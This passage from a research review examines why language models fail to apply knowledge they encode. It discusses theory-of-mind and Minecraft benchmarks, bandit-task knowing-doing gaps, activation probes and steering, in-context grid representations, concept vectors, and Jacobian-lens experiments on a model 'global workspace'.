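| OpenToM, Qwen | 46.5% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 47.4% |
| OpenToM, Llama | 46.1% | 40.9% | 61.5% | 51.8% |
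| OpenToM, GPT-oss | 35.1% | 35.9% | 26.2% | 36.7% |
| DynToM, Qwen | 30.5% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| DynToM, Llama | 29.6% | 15.9% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DynToM, GPT-oss | 16.6% | 11.7% | 12.1% | 13.5% |

The large gap appears mostly on SimpleToM. On DynToM, Qwen did better at describing changes than at identifying single states, which couldn't happen if application always built on recognition and the two sets of questions were equally hard. The questions probably differ in difficulty, so the size of a gap depends partly on which questions a benchmark includes. A fourth benchmark, Hi-ToM, tests whether models can tell what one character thinks another character thinks, and doesn't separate recognition from application. Answered examples raised Llama's Hi-ToM score from 41.4% to 60.3% and Qwen's from 40.7% to 60.6%. GPT-oss gained most from extra training, which raised its score from 32.6%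 to 47.3%.

For DynToM, Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a table with the correct states of mind in all five scenes. Overall scores rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. So these models had trouble using the information even when they didn't have to find it.

All three models are small, but Saxena and colleagues report that SimpleToM's creators had found a similar pattern in a larger one, GPT-4o, whose predictions rose from 49.5% to 82.8% correct with the reminder. The gap may be narrower in newer models that reason before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which covers GPT-5 and Claude models, links reasoning to steadier performance on such tasks. But the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate because developers often don't let users switch it off.

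### Knowing what to find out

In other tasks, a model has to realise that it is missing some knowledge before it can apply any. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, using the video game Minecraft, where players can build circuits from a material called redstone. The models had to build devices that light lamps all at once or in a given sequence when someone presses a button. A redstone signal fades out after 15 blocks. Components called repeaters restore it, but they delay it and pass it in only one direction, so a circuit that works for four lamps may fail for 32.

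Each model attempted 25 tasks, at five levels of difficulty, eight times each. The models could press the button up to 50 times per task to test a device. Zhou and colleagues then added two kinds of help. The first was a hint about what to investigate, such as "signal flow direction", without the answer. The second was a "scientist", a copy of the model instructed to run controlled experiments and record the results in a shared notebook.

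| Tasks solved | No help | Hints | Hints and scientist | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

Zhou and colleagues use the gain from hints to measure how badly a model identifies what it needs to know, and the gain from the scientist to measure how badly it experiments. They attribute the remaining failures to difficulty applying knowledge. They also varied the format of the scientist's notes. Gemini solved 58.0% of the tasks with free-form summaries and 64.0% when each note had to state a claim, its evidence, the conditions under which it holds and an example. So about half of the scientist's benefit to Gemini depended on the format of the notes.

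They conclude that the ability to apply knowledge is improving rapidly, while identifying what to find out is becoming a major obstacle for the best models. The figures only partly support this. The application gap is smaller for stronger models, but it is still the largest gap for every model. Hints added about as much for Gemini (26.5 points) as for Qwen3-32B (27 points), so identification isn't getting worse, but it doesn't seem to improve along with everything else. These findings compare stronger and weaker models at one point in time, and the models in the table now have successors.

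The unsolved share also covers much more than applying knowledge, including spatial reasoning, writing code and keeping track of a long task. No model solved any task at the hardest level, even with both kinds of help. That level makes up a fifth of the tasks, so it accounts for 20 of the 36 points that Gemini lost. On the other four levels, Gemini solved 80% of the tasks with help.

The hints come close to testing selection, but they don't show whether a model already knew the rule. A model given the hint "signal decay" might discover the rule by running an experiment. Because many facts about redstone are widely known, it might instead recall a rule from its training data that it hadn't used. Only the recalled rule would be inert knowledge. Asking each model about the rules beforehand would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

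### When the right method goes wrong

Models can also fail after finding the right approach. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 said 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, the model explained the method correctly, using the same two numbers as an example and comparing them correctly. Zhang concludes that the problem is execution rather than access to knowledge, and argues that the design of these networks makes reliable execution impossible without outside tools.

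But the correct worked example suggests that the model failed at least partly because it didn't select the procedure. It compared the numbers correctly when explaining the procedure, but went wrong when asked a plain question about the same numbers. Other evidence in the paper supports this explanation. GPT-4o defended the wrong answer by mentioning software versions, and version 9.11 does come after version 9.9. When Zhang had an older model, LLaMA2-7B, complete the phrase "9.11 is a", it produced words such as "day" and "tragedy", whereas "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". A model that treats 9.11 as a date or a version number has the wrong representation, however well it can calculate. The analysis leaves out models that reason at length before they answer, so it doesn't show that they have the same limits.

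Work on the "knowing–doing gap" provides clearer cases. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between several options, or arms, with unknown average rewards. A standard method, called UCB, gives each arm a score and picks the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of choices so far and *n* is how often the player has chosen that arm. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over ten tries and arm B 0.5 over two. Their scores are about 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 and 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08, so the method picks B, because the player knows less about it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had the model Gemma 2 27B write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the arm with the highest score 89% of the time, but did not reliably choose it.

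*PaperGuide* (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a version of the task with three arms. The model identified the best arm in only 13.7% of steps, and in those steps it chose that arm 41.6% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected from random choice. After training on a different task, finding information in scientific papers, it followed its own correct reasoning 50.3% of the time. In these experiments, the prompt determines which method to use and the model's calculation gives the answer, but the model often fails to act on that answer.

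Newer models still make execution errors, although on harder problems. *PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about systems that change from one state to another. In one category, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.5% on the easiest problems to 69.0% on the hardest, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 94.0% to 54.5%. Weaker models scored about 50% there, which is probably what guessing gives. In another category, letting GPT-5.6 Luna reason for longer raised its score on the easiest problems from 11.2% to 64.8%. The extra reasoning may have improved selection as well as execution, but accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder, which suggests that many of the errors were in execution.

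Different models can fail the same problem for different reasons. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) includes a task about how emissions spread downwind, which no model solved. The strongest models got the rest of the calculation right but misreported which set of parameters they had used. Mid-level models put the weather conditions in the wrong category or altered the formulas, and weak models made mistakes with signs, units and arithmetic. Choosing the wrong category is close to a failure of selection, while dropping a minus sign is a failure of execution. A benchmark that checks only the final answer scores all these errors the same.

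Having judges score a model's plan separately from its solution can help distinguish planning from implementation, but the judges may disagree. *ISA-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models this way on programming puzzles, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. In one comparison, the judges disagreed about which of two groups had the larger gap between planning and implementation. In another case, Gemma 4 31B used its entire output budget on reasoning, and the grading program then tried to run that reasoning as code, so we can learn almost nothing about the model's plan from the result.

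Language models don't reliably identify their own mistakes when asked. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models work out and apply the laws of invented worlds, such as one in which force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of the 30 trials where a model had made a mistake, it answered that it had made none.

Models can also get the answer right without the knowledge that it seems to require. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) compared models' predictions about physical scenes with their results on five simpler tests of whether they understood the scene. Models that passed all five tests made hardly any better predictions than models that failed at least one, and sometimes made worse ones. The models must often have had some other way to reach the answer, which *b* stands for in the first section's formula.

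### Four conditions that would isolate selection

Researchers could test whether selection is the obstacle by giving a model the same problem under four conditions. One example is the disguised car sequencing problem, in which knapsacks replaced the cars.

1. Define: the model explains what a car sequencing problem is.
2. No hint: it solves the knapsack version.
3. Hint: it solves the knapsack version after reading that this is a form of car sequencing.
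4. Representation supplied: it receives the variables and constraints for the knapsacks and only has to find a solution.

Each attempt needs a new conversation, so that the definition doesn't act as a hint. The pattern of results then suggests what went wrong:

| Define | No hint | Hint | Representation supplied | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Selecting the concept |
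| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Fitting the concept to the story |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Carrying out the solution |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Lacking the concept |

The second row describes a solver who knows that the knapsacks are a car sequencing problem but can't work out what corresponds to the cars. In an experiment with only a hint, this failure would look like poor execution.

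Models can give different answers to the same problem, so researchers would compare success rates. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems without a hint, 75% with one and 85% with the representation supplied. The hint then adds 35 percentage points and the supplied representation adds another 10. The remaining 15 points are execution failures. If 10% of the problems can be solved without the concept, the first section's formula gives a selection rate of (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) ≈ 0.46.

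Two controls would make these figures more trustworthy. Some problems should look as if they need the concept when they don't, to catch models that follow any hint they get. Some hints should also name an irrelevant concept, in case any hint makes the model try harder. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) has a control of this kind. It uses definitions for which a model failed to produce the right word in 21 attempts. When given the first letter, the model often produced the word, and the researchers compared this with giving first letters that pointed to a made-up word or to a different real one. Even so, the model may have searched for any word that fits both the definition and the letter, rather than retrieving the word as a person would.

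The studies in this section include some of the four conditions, but none includes all of them for the same problems:

| | Define | No hint | Hint | Representation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, every task names the concept | No |
| Saxena and colleagues | In part, models recognise the belief in each story | Yes | Yes, on SimpleToM | Yes, on DynToM |
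| Zhou and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *LLMs are Greedy Agents* | Yes | No | Yes, the prompt names the method | In part, models calculate the scores themselves |

Saxena and colleagues come closest to isolating failures of selection. Their reminder suggests that Llama often failed to use a belief it had recognised, and their table of mental states suggests that the same model could do little with correct information about a longer story. But the two results come from different benchmarks, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much of either failure was due to selection.

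## Information that a model encodes but does not use

When a model gives a wrong answer, its activations may still contain information that points to the right one. Hints can reveal this only indirectly, by changing the model's answers. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the right answer from the activations, then compare its answer with the model's.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the activations just before each model named an option and trained two probes on them. The "knowledge probe" learned to predict the correct option, and the "prediction probe" the option the model was about to choose. Every question appeared with its options in several orders, so a probe could not do well just by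 favouring option A.

The "knowledge-prediction gap" is the difference between what a model encodes and what it answers. Park and colleagues measured how much more accurate the knowledge probe was than the model, how often the two chose the same option, and how far apart their probabilities for the options were. These are some of the results for Llama on new questions:

| Benchmark | Subject | Llama correct | Knowledge probe correct | Both chose the same option |
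|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age | Stereotypes about age | 59.9% | 89.1% | 59.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | 56.7% | 76.3% | 62.1% |
| BBH-Algorithmic | Logic puzzles | 45.1% | 50.7% | 62.1% |
| GSM8k | School maths problems | 32.6% | 36.6% | 53.7% |
| MMLU STEM | Science and maths exams | 54.7% | 54.9% | 91.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 85.0% | 85.2% | 98.0% |

The probe's lead was largest on stereotypes and misconceptions, smaller on reasoning and close to zero on most tests of factual knowledge. The pattern was similar for Qwen, where the probe led by 21.3 points on TruthfulQA.

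When a probe and a model disagree, the model doesn't always have unused knowledge. On GSM8k the two chose different options for 46.3% of the questions, but the probe was only 4 points more accurate, and neither did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The models also had to answer immediately. Qwen got 47.8% of these questions right under that constraint but 91.6% when it could answer freely, which suggests that it mainly lacked room to do the calculation.

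The large gaps have another possible explanation. The knowledge probe trains on thousands of examples from the same benchmark with the correct answers attached, so it can learn which answers tend to be correct there. In the BBQ questions, "undetermined" is correct about half the time because the text doesn't give enough information to choose another answer. Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the probes in 38% to 51%. The probes may have chosen it more often partly because they learned from the training examples how often it is correct. But choosing it every time would give a score of only about 50%, and the probe scored 89.1% on the age questions. Llama's activations must therefore contain a good deal of information about whether a question can be answered from the text.

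Most probes trained on one benchmark did not work on others, although they should have if they detected a general signal of what the model takes to be true. In one of the better cases, Park and colleagues used a pair of probes trained on TruthfulQA to correct Llama's answers on BBQ-Age. This raised agreement by 5.7 points, compared with about 22 points for probes trained on BBQ-Age itself.

### Pushing the model towards the probe's answer

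Park and colleagues made these corrections by changing the activations. Suppose a question has two options, and a positive score on either probe favours A. If the knowledge probe gives +3 and the prediction probe gives −1, the model is about to choose B although the knowledge probe favours A. The method makes the smallest change to the activations that raises the prediction probe's score to match the knowledge probe's. In practice, the researchers multiplied this target score by 10 or 30 to make the change larger.

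Changing six layers in this way raised Llama's score from 56.7% to 73.5% on TruthfulQA and from 59.9% to 76.8% on BBQ-Age, but only from 32.6% to 36.6% on GSM8k. Qwen gained less. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowledge probe scored 80.1%.

The experiment shows that the activations picked out by the prediction probe influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the right answer in a usable form, because the intervention feeds the knowledge probe's answer into the model. Accuracy should rise whenever that answer is better than the model's own. Inserting textbook answers the same way would presumably raise it too.

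The same intervention raised Qwen's score on open-ended TruthfulQA questions from 41.7% to 44.2%, which is some evidence of a more general effect. Its scores on BBQ-Age and GSM8k hardly changed.

### Choosing a fair comparison for a probe

Researchers usually prefer linear probes because they are too simple to learn most tasks themselves. But even a linear probe's results can seem stronger than they are. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right value in 73.9% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly, 37 times the rate expected from guessing among about 50 values.

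*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. In its task, a model reads a list that gives each of several names a job, then some irrelevant text, and has to say which job belongs to one of the names. There are 25 possible jobs, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. But if the list has five names, a probe that detects only which jobs appeared, not who has them, is right 20% of the time. The 37-fold figure would also shrink if only a few of the 50 values appeared in the text. Even a probe that beats the stricter baseline doesn't show why the model chose wrongly.

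One remedy is to train a probe to predict how an activation affects the model's answer, instead of predicting the correct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying activations from runs where a model reasoned step by step into runs where it had to answer directly. This produced the right answer for 17% of the copied activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes then learned to predict which activations would produce the right answer when copied. Such a probe can still rely on a by-product, but the activations it learns to identify have been shown to change the answer.

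A probe can also miss information that affects the model's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the output even though three decoding methods had all failed to read the answer.

### Processing a text and producing an answer

Rewording or rearranging a prompt can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. The model may have encoded the text differently, or encoded it the same way but used it differently. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities using models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

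The models made yes-or-no judgements about short texts, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or a situation plausible. In one text, Ali is 35 years older than Wei and is also Wei's child, so the right answer is "no". One version of the prompt put the instruction before the text, another put it after, and a third replaced it with four answered examples. For each version, the researchers trained probes to read the correct judgement from the activations at the text's tokens, which they call processing, and at the answer's tokens, which they call production.

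The probes on the text were about equally accurate with all three prompts, varying by at most 0.7 percentage points either way, while the probes on the answer varied by up to 2.2 points. A token's activations can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the text came first, the instruction couldn't have affected how the model encoded it. The probes on the text were still about as accurate in that case, so the models must encode much of the information needed for the judgement before they process the instruction that specifies which judgement to make.

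The models' answers were much less stable, staying the same across all three prompts for only 48% of the texts. The models' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the amount of information the probes found at the answer, and −0.15 with the amount they found at the text.

Part of the closer relation is expected, because the answer's tokens include the model's own "yes" or "no" and a probe could partly be detecting that word. The probes at the answer matched the model's behaviour best in the early layers. This would fit the explanation, since early layers still largely reflect the word itself.

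Waldis and colleagues therefore also intervened, by preventing later tokens from drawing on the instruction. When they did this for every token after the instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 58 points, from about 66% to about 8%, but the probes lost only 0.8 points at the text and 3 points at the answer. The drop in the models' accuracy is less revealing than it looks, because 8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Without access to the question, the models had probably stopped answering "yes" or "no" at all.

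In a better test, the instruction was blocked only while the models processed the text, and accuracy fell by just 4 points. The models therefore hardly needed the instruction to encode the text, which supports the conclusion that sensitivity to prompts arises mostly when a model produces its answer. Similarly, training models to follow instructions added much more information at the answer than at the text.

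Instructions also influence what people take in while reading. If a model encodes a text in much the same way whatever its task, it may have the information for several methods available, and the prompt then affects which information it uses. However, these experiments changed the instruction and kept the text the same. Disguising a car sequencing problem as one about knapsacks changes the text, so the results don't show that a model would encode the two versions alike.

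### Inferring a grid and failing to use it

A model can also form a new representation while it reads. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied this with unrelated words placed on a grid. This is an invented example:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | chair | river | lamp |
| stone | cloud | piano | glove |
| train | candle | tiger | bread |
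| window | shoe | ladder | salt |

The model's only information about the grid is a long random walk from one word to a neighbouring word, such as "apple chair cloud stone train candle". As the walk gets longer, the activations for neighbouring words become more alike, until the distances between activations roughly match the distances between words on the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this earlier finding in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B, and then tested whether the models could use the grid.

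In the first test, a model had to name a word that could come next in the walk. In the "prefilled" condition, the walk appeared in the model's own unfinished reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the "instruction" condition, the walk appeared in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the model's reply. The models reliably chose a valid word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, and a longer walk didn't improve their performance. Yet their activations matched the grid at least as well in the instruction condition as in the prefilled one.

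The second test followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down". In the invented grid, this rule turns "chair" into "candle" and "lamp" into "bread", and the model would have to work out that "river" becomes "tiger". On grids of 16 words, the models got about 40% right, both for this rule and for moving one step down.

These scores are only slightly better than simple tricks would give. For the one-step rule, a model that named any word it had seen next to the given one would be right 33% of the time. That trick doesn't work for the two-step rule, but a model could rule out the words already used. The six examples in the prompt use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses a thirteenth, so picking one of the remaining three would also be right a third of the time.

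When Lepori and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75% right. So the models could often learn the rule from the examples, and their main difficulty was with the grid. Showing them several complete rounds of walks and examples first didn't help much, which suggests that they weren't just failing to connect the two parts of the prompt.

The researchers call these representations "inert", but the models may have failed partly because the information was missing where they needed it. When the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, their activations matched the grid less well than during the walk. The researchers only read the activations, so they can't tell whether this weaker match caused the failures.

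Models do use these representations for some purposes. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each place on a hidden grid could produce any of four words. The model learned to give higher scores to words from neighbouring places, even for pairs of words it had never seen together. That fits the prefilled condition, in which the models used what they had learned to continue the walk.

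Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to four reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did much better than the smaller models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Most could still name a valid next word in a walk on a grid, so they could continue the pattern without being able to apply a rule to it.

The models scored better, but not perfectly, when told the size of the grid and that the examples linked one position to another. When given the coordinates, both Gemini models got nearly everything right. So the models had some trouble identifying a grid as the right representation, and more trouble working out where each word belonged. All four models are from 2025, and later models might do better.

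### Grouping problems by surface or by concept

A model might group problems by the objects in them, as Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's physics undergraduates did, or by how to solve them. Researchers can investigate this by checking which problems produce similar activations in the model.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles from 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the grid may show a hollow rectangle surrounded by small markers, and the rule may be to turn everything inside the rectangle green.

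The researchers recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read three examples of a puzzle. They then calculated how often a puzzle was closer to another with the same label than to one with a different label. Random groupings would give 50%. In the early layers, puzzles with the same layout were closest together. Grouping by action then overtook grouping by layout and peaked at layer 39:

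| Label | Example | Score at layer 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Change an object's colour | 73.4% |
| Concept | Inside and outside | 64.5% |
| Layout | Hollow rectangle with markers around it | 62.5% |
| Selection | Objects inside the rectangle | 57.7% |

Puzzles that require the same action may simply look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison with puzzles that had the same type of layout and similar sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The score for actions fell only to 71.6%, compared with about 60% for the measured visual features alone. The later layers therefore seem to encode something about what the solver has to do as well as how the grids look.

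In every layer, the model grouped puzzles less strongly by concept than by action, and the 64.5% score for concept may overstate how well it grouped them by more abstract ideas. Half of the 16 concepts are themselves kinds of action, such as copying or counting. The other half, including "inside and outside", mostly determine which objects the rule applies to, and this kind of selection had the lowest of the four scores.

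The model's grouping may still be reasonable, because a solver has to know which action to carry out, and two puzzles that both involve the inside of a shape can need different actions. The model seems to have gone beyond the objects that the undergraduates used, but not as far as the benchmark's concepts. It also often applied the rule inconsistently, solving at least one of ten test grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Because Mondorf and colleagues only read the activations, we don't know whether the groups help the model solve anything.

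*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports a similar result for written solutions to maths problems. The researchers sorted the solutions into clusters, once by their words and once by the model's activations. In 81.8% of the word-based clusters, a single topic dominated, compared with only 36.9% of the activation-based ones. Random clusters would also mix topics, so this alone wouldn't show that the activations reflect the approach. But two independent judges found a common approach in 77% to 82% of the activation-based clusters.

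### Mathematical concepts and the words that go with them

Texts that use the same method tend to share vocabulary, so activations that seem to encode a method may only encode those shared words. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this with 201 mathematical concepts, including 35 techniques. One technique was induction, which proves a claim for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first and that, whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

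Gangloff computed a "concept vector" for each concept by averaging a model's activations over texts about the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. A text scores highly on the vector if its activations point in the same direction. Two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 then worked through maths problems, and Gangloff checked whether solutions that used a technique scored higher on that technique's concept vector than solutions that didn't.

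The next table gives the chance that a solution using a technique scored higher than one that didn't, among problems from the same area of maths. Guessing would give 0.50. One set of labels came from fixed rules that assigned a technique to each problem, and the other came from a language model's judgement of which techniques each solution used.

| Model and labels | Word statistics alone | Concept vectors | Concept vectors after removing word statistics |
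|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fixed rules | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 7B, judge | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 32B, fixed rules | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 32B, judge | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The concept vectors detected techniques, but simple statistics of the words in the solution did about as well. Those statistics can identify a technique even when the solution doesn't name it, because a solution that uses induction, for example, will often contain phrases such as "base case". Once Gangloff removed the part of the vectors' scores that word statistics could predict, nothing useful remained. The scores also rose only when a solution first mentioned a technique, and they didn't predict whether the answer was correct. So the concept vectors gave no evidence that a model had selected a technique before writing about it.

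Concept vectors may just be a poor tool for finding such a sign. The vector for "abelian group" measured what a text was about rather than whether the concept applied. The whole numbers under addition are abelian, since 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2. S₃, the group of all ways to rearrange three objects, isn't abelian, because the order of two rearrangements can affect the result. Yet texts about S₃ scored higher on the vector than texts about the whole numbers, probably because S₃ is a standard example of a group that isn't abelian.

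A probe trained on true and false statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group" did much better. It had to distinguish true statements from close errors, where the object belongs to a broader category but not to the one named. On the same scale as in the table, it scored about 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one, even for categories that were not in its training data. A probe that used only word counts failed. The models therefore encoded which objects belong to which categories, but the concept vectors did not capture this information. The same explanation could apply to the result for techniques, and would help reconcile that result with the finding that solutions cluster by approach.

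Gangloff also tested whether concept vectors affect what a model writes by adding them to its activations during writing. The effect was weak. When the smaller model was already writing about a closely related concept, mentions of the target concept's name rose from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 per 100 words. On unrelated problems, the name almost never appeared. Adding the vector raised the text's score on that vector more than inserting a sentence about the concept did, but a language model acting as judge detected the inserted sentence and found no difference after the vector was added. Adding a vector can therefore raise a text's measured score for a concept without making the text more about it.

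A different direction, which Gangloff found with the Jacobian lens, does make a model write a concept's name. It also weakly predicted the name 64 tokens in advance, with a score of 0.59. To test whether the model used this early information, Gangloff removed the direction from the activations for the text written so far and let the smaller model continue. The share of continuations containing the name fell by only about 1 percentage point when the name had been 64 tokens away, and by 7 points when it had been 16 tokens away. Removing the direction from the newly written tokens instead lowered the share by 33 to 41 points.

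## When information inside a model becomes available for flexible use

When a language model continues a text whose lines all break at about the same width, it usually breaks its own lines there too. To do this, it must keep some record of how long the current line is, but this doesn't mean it can also state that length or calculate with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined what changes inside a model when a task calls for such information. Most of their experiments used the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

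Global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, holds that the brain does most of its work in specialised systems that run separately, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that serves the same function in a language model. They take no position on whether it is related to subjective experience.

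### The Jacobian lens

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gangloff also used to find a direction that makes a model write a concept's name. It measures how a small change in the activations affects what the model is likely to say later. Suppose an experimenter nudges a middle layer's activations in some direction, and the score for the word "spider" rises at the same token or a later one. If this happens in many texts, the average effect over a thousand texts will be high, and the direction probably has something to do with spiders in general. An effect that appears in only one unusual text will average close to zero.

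Let *x* be the activations at one token in the layer under study, and *y* the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian, ∂*y*/∂*x*, is a table of how much each number in *y* changes per unit of change in each number in *x*. The lens averages these tables over tokens and over 1,000 short texts:

*J* = average of ∂*y*/∂*x*

To read a layer, one multiplies its activations by *J* and applies the model's own final step:

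lens(*x*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *x*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* gives each token a score, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to output, now or later. The lists are most informative in the middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly noise, and in the last few they show little more than the next token.

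Each token also has a lens vector, the direction that raises that token's score. Unlike a probe, a lens vector is derived from an average effect on the output, but the model may not use that direction in any particular text.

There are more lens vectors than dimensions in the activations, so together they could reproduce any activations. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that one can build by adding up a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a model's activations is the closest match of this kind, and the rest is whatever the match leaves out. The same numbers carry both parts, so the J-space is not a separate compartment of the network.

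Gurnee and colleagues test whether a concept matters by swapping it for another. In an invented example, the activations contain 5 units of the "spider" vector, 1 unit of the "ant" vector and a remainder. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the remainder alone:

new activations = old activations − 4 × spider + 4 × ant

Sonnet normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After this kind of swap, it answers 6, although neither animal's name appears in the text.

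### Counting the characters in a line

In the line-length experiment, the model saw a short passage with lines of similar width and had to do one of three tasks. The table gives the results for one passage. The swap exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Number words near the top of the lens list | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
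| Continue the passage | Nowhere | Breaks the line at about the right place | The same |
| Give the number of characters | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

Across 11 passages, the model did all three tasks correctly nearly every time. Numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-space when the model only had to continue the text. They were fairly common when it had to report the count, and most common when it had to find the first letter. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the line breaks. It wasn't perfectly precise, since 46 should have become 66.

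The first-letter question is the most informative of the three. The model never writes the number, so number words can't appear in the lens merely because the model is about to say them. The model has to use the count in a further step, and the count is more prominent in the lens here than it is for the other two questions.

The swap's failure to move the line breaks is weak evidence, because when the lens finds no numbers there is almost nothing to exchange and we should expect little effect. The model's lines still break in the right place, which is the evidence that it represents the information in another form. That form need not be a count, because to wrap text a model only has to determine whether the next word fits, and it could do so by tracking the remaining space.

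Even so, the question clearly changed what the model could do with its information about length. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe this as automatically used information becoming available on demand. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific theory behind the study. The result also recalls Elga and Rayo's patient, who could post a card through a slot but could not report the slot's angle. Unlike the patient, the model can report the information when asked.

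The wording of a request matters too. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to silently keep track of line widths, between 14% and 56% of the numbers at the top of the lens list were correct, depending on the phrasing.

### A Spanish passage and four kinds of task

A second experiment avoids the problem of having nothing to swap. The model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, then did one of four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on knowing it, continuing the passage, or saying whether the language changed partway through. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

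| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes, when one sentence is in French | Yes | Yes |

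The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answer when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had little effect on the other two tasks. So a concept can be in the J-space without influencing the current task, much as a probe can read information that a model doesn't use.

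Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one. A simpler possibility is that the model continued the Spanish text by relying on the Spanish words in it, which the swap didn't change. The experiment can't fully distinguish a task that doesn't use the swapped concept from one that uses it alongside plenty of other evidence.

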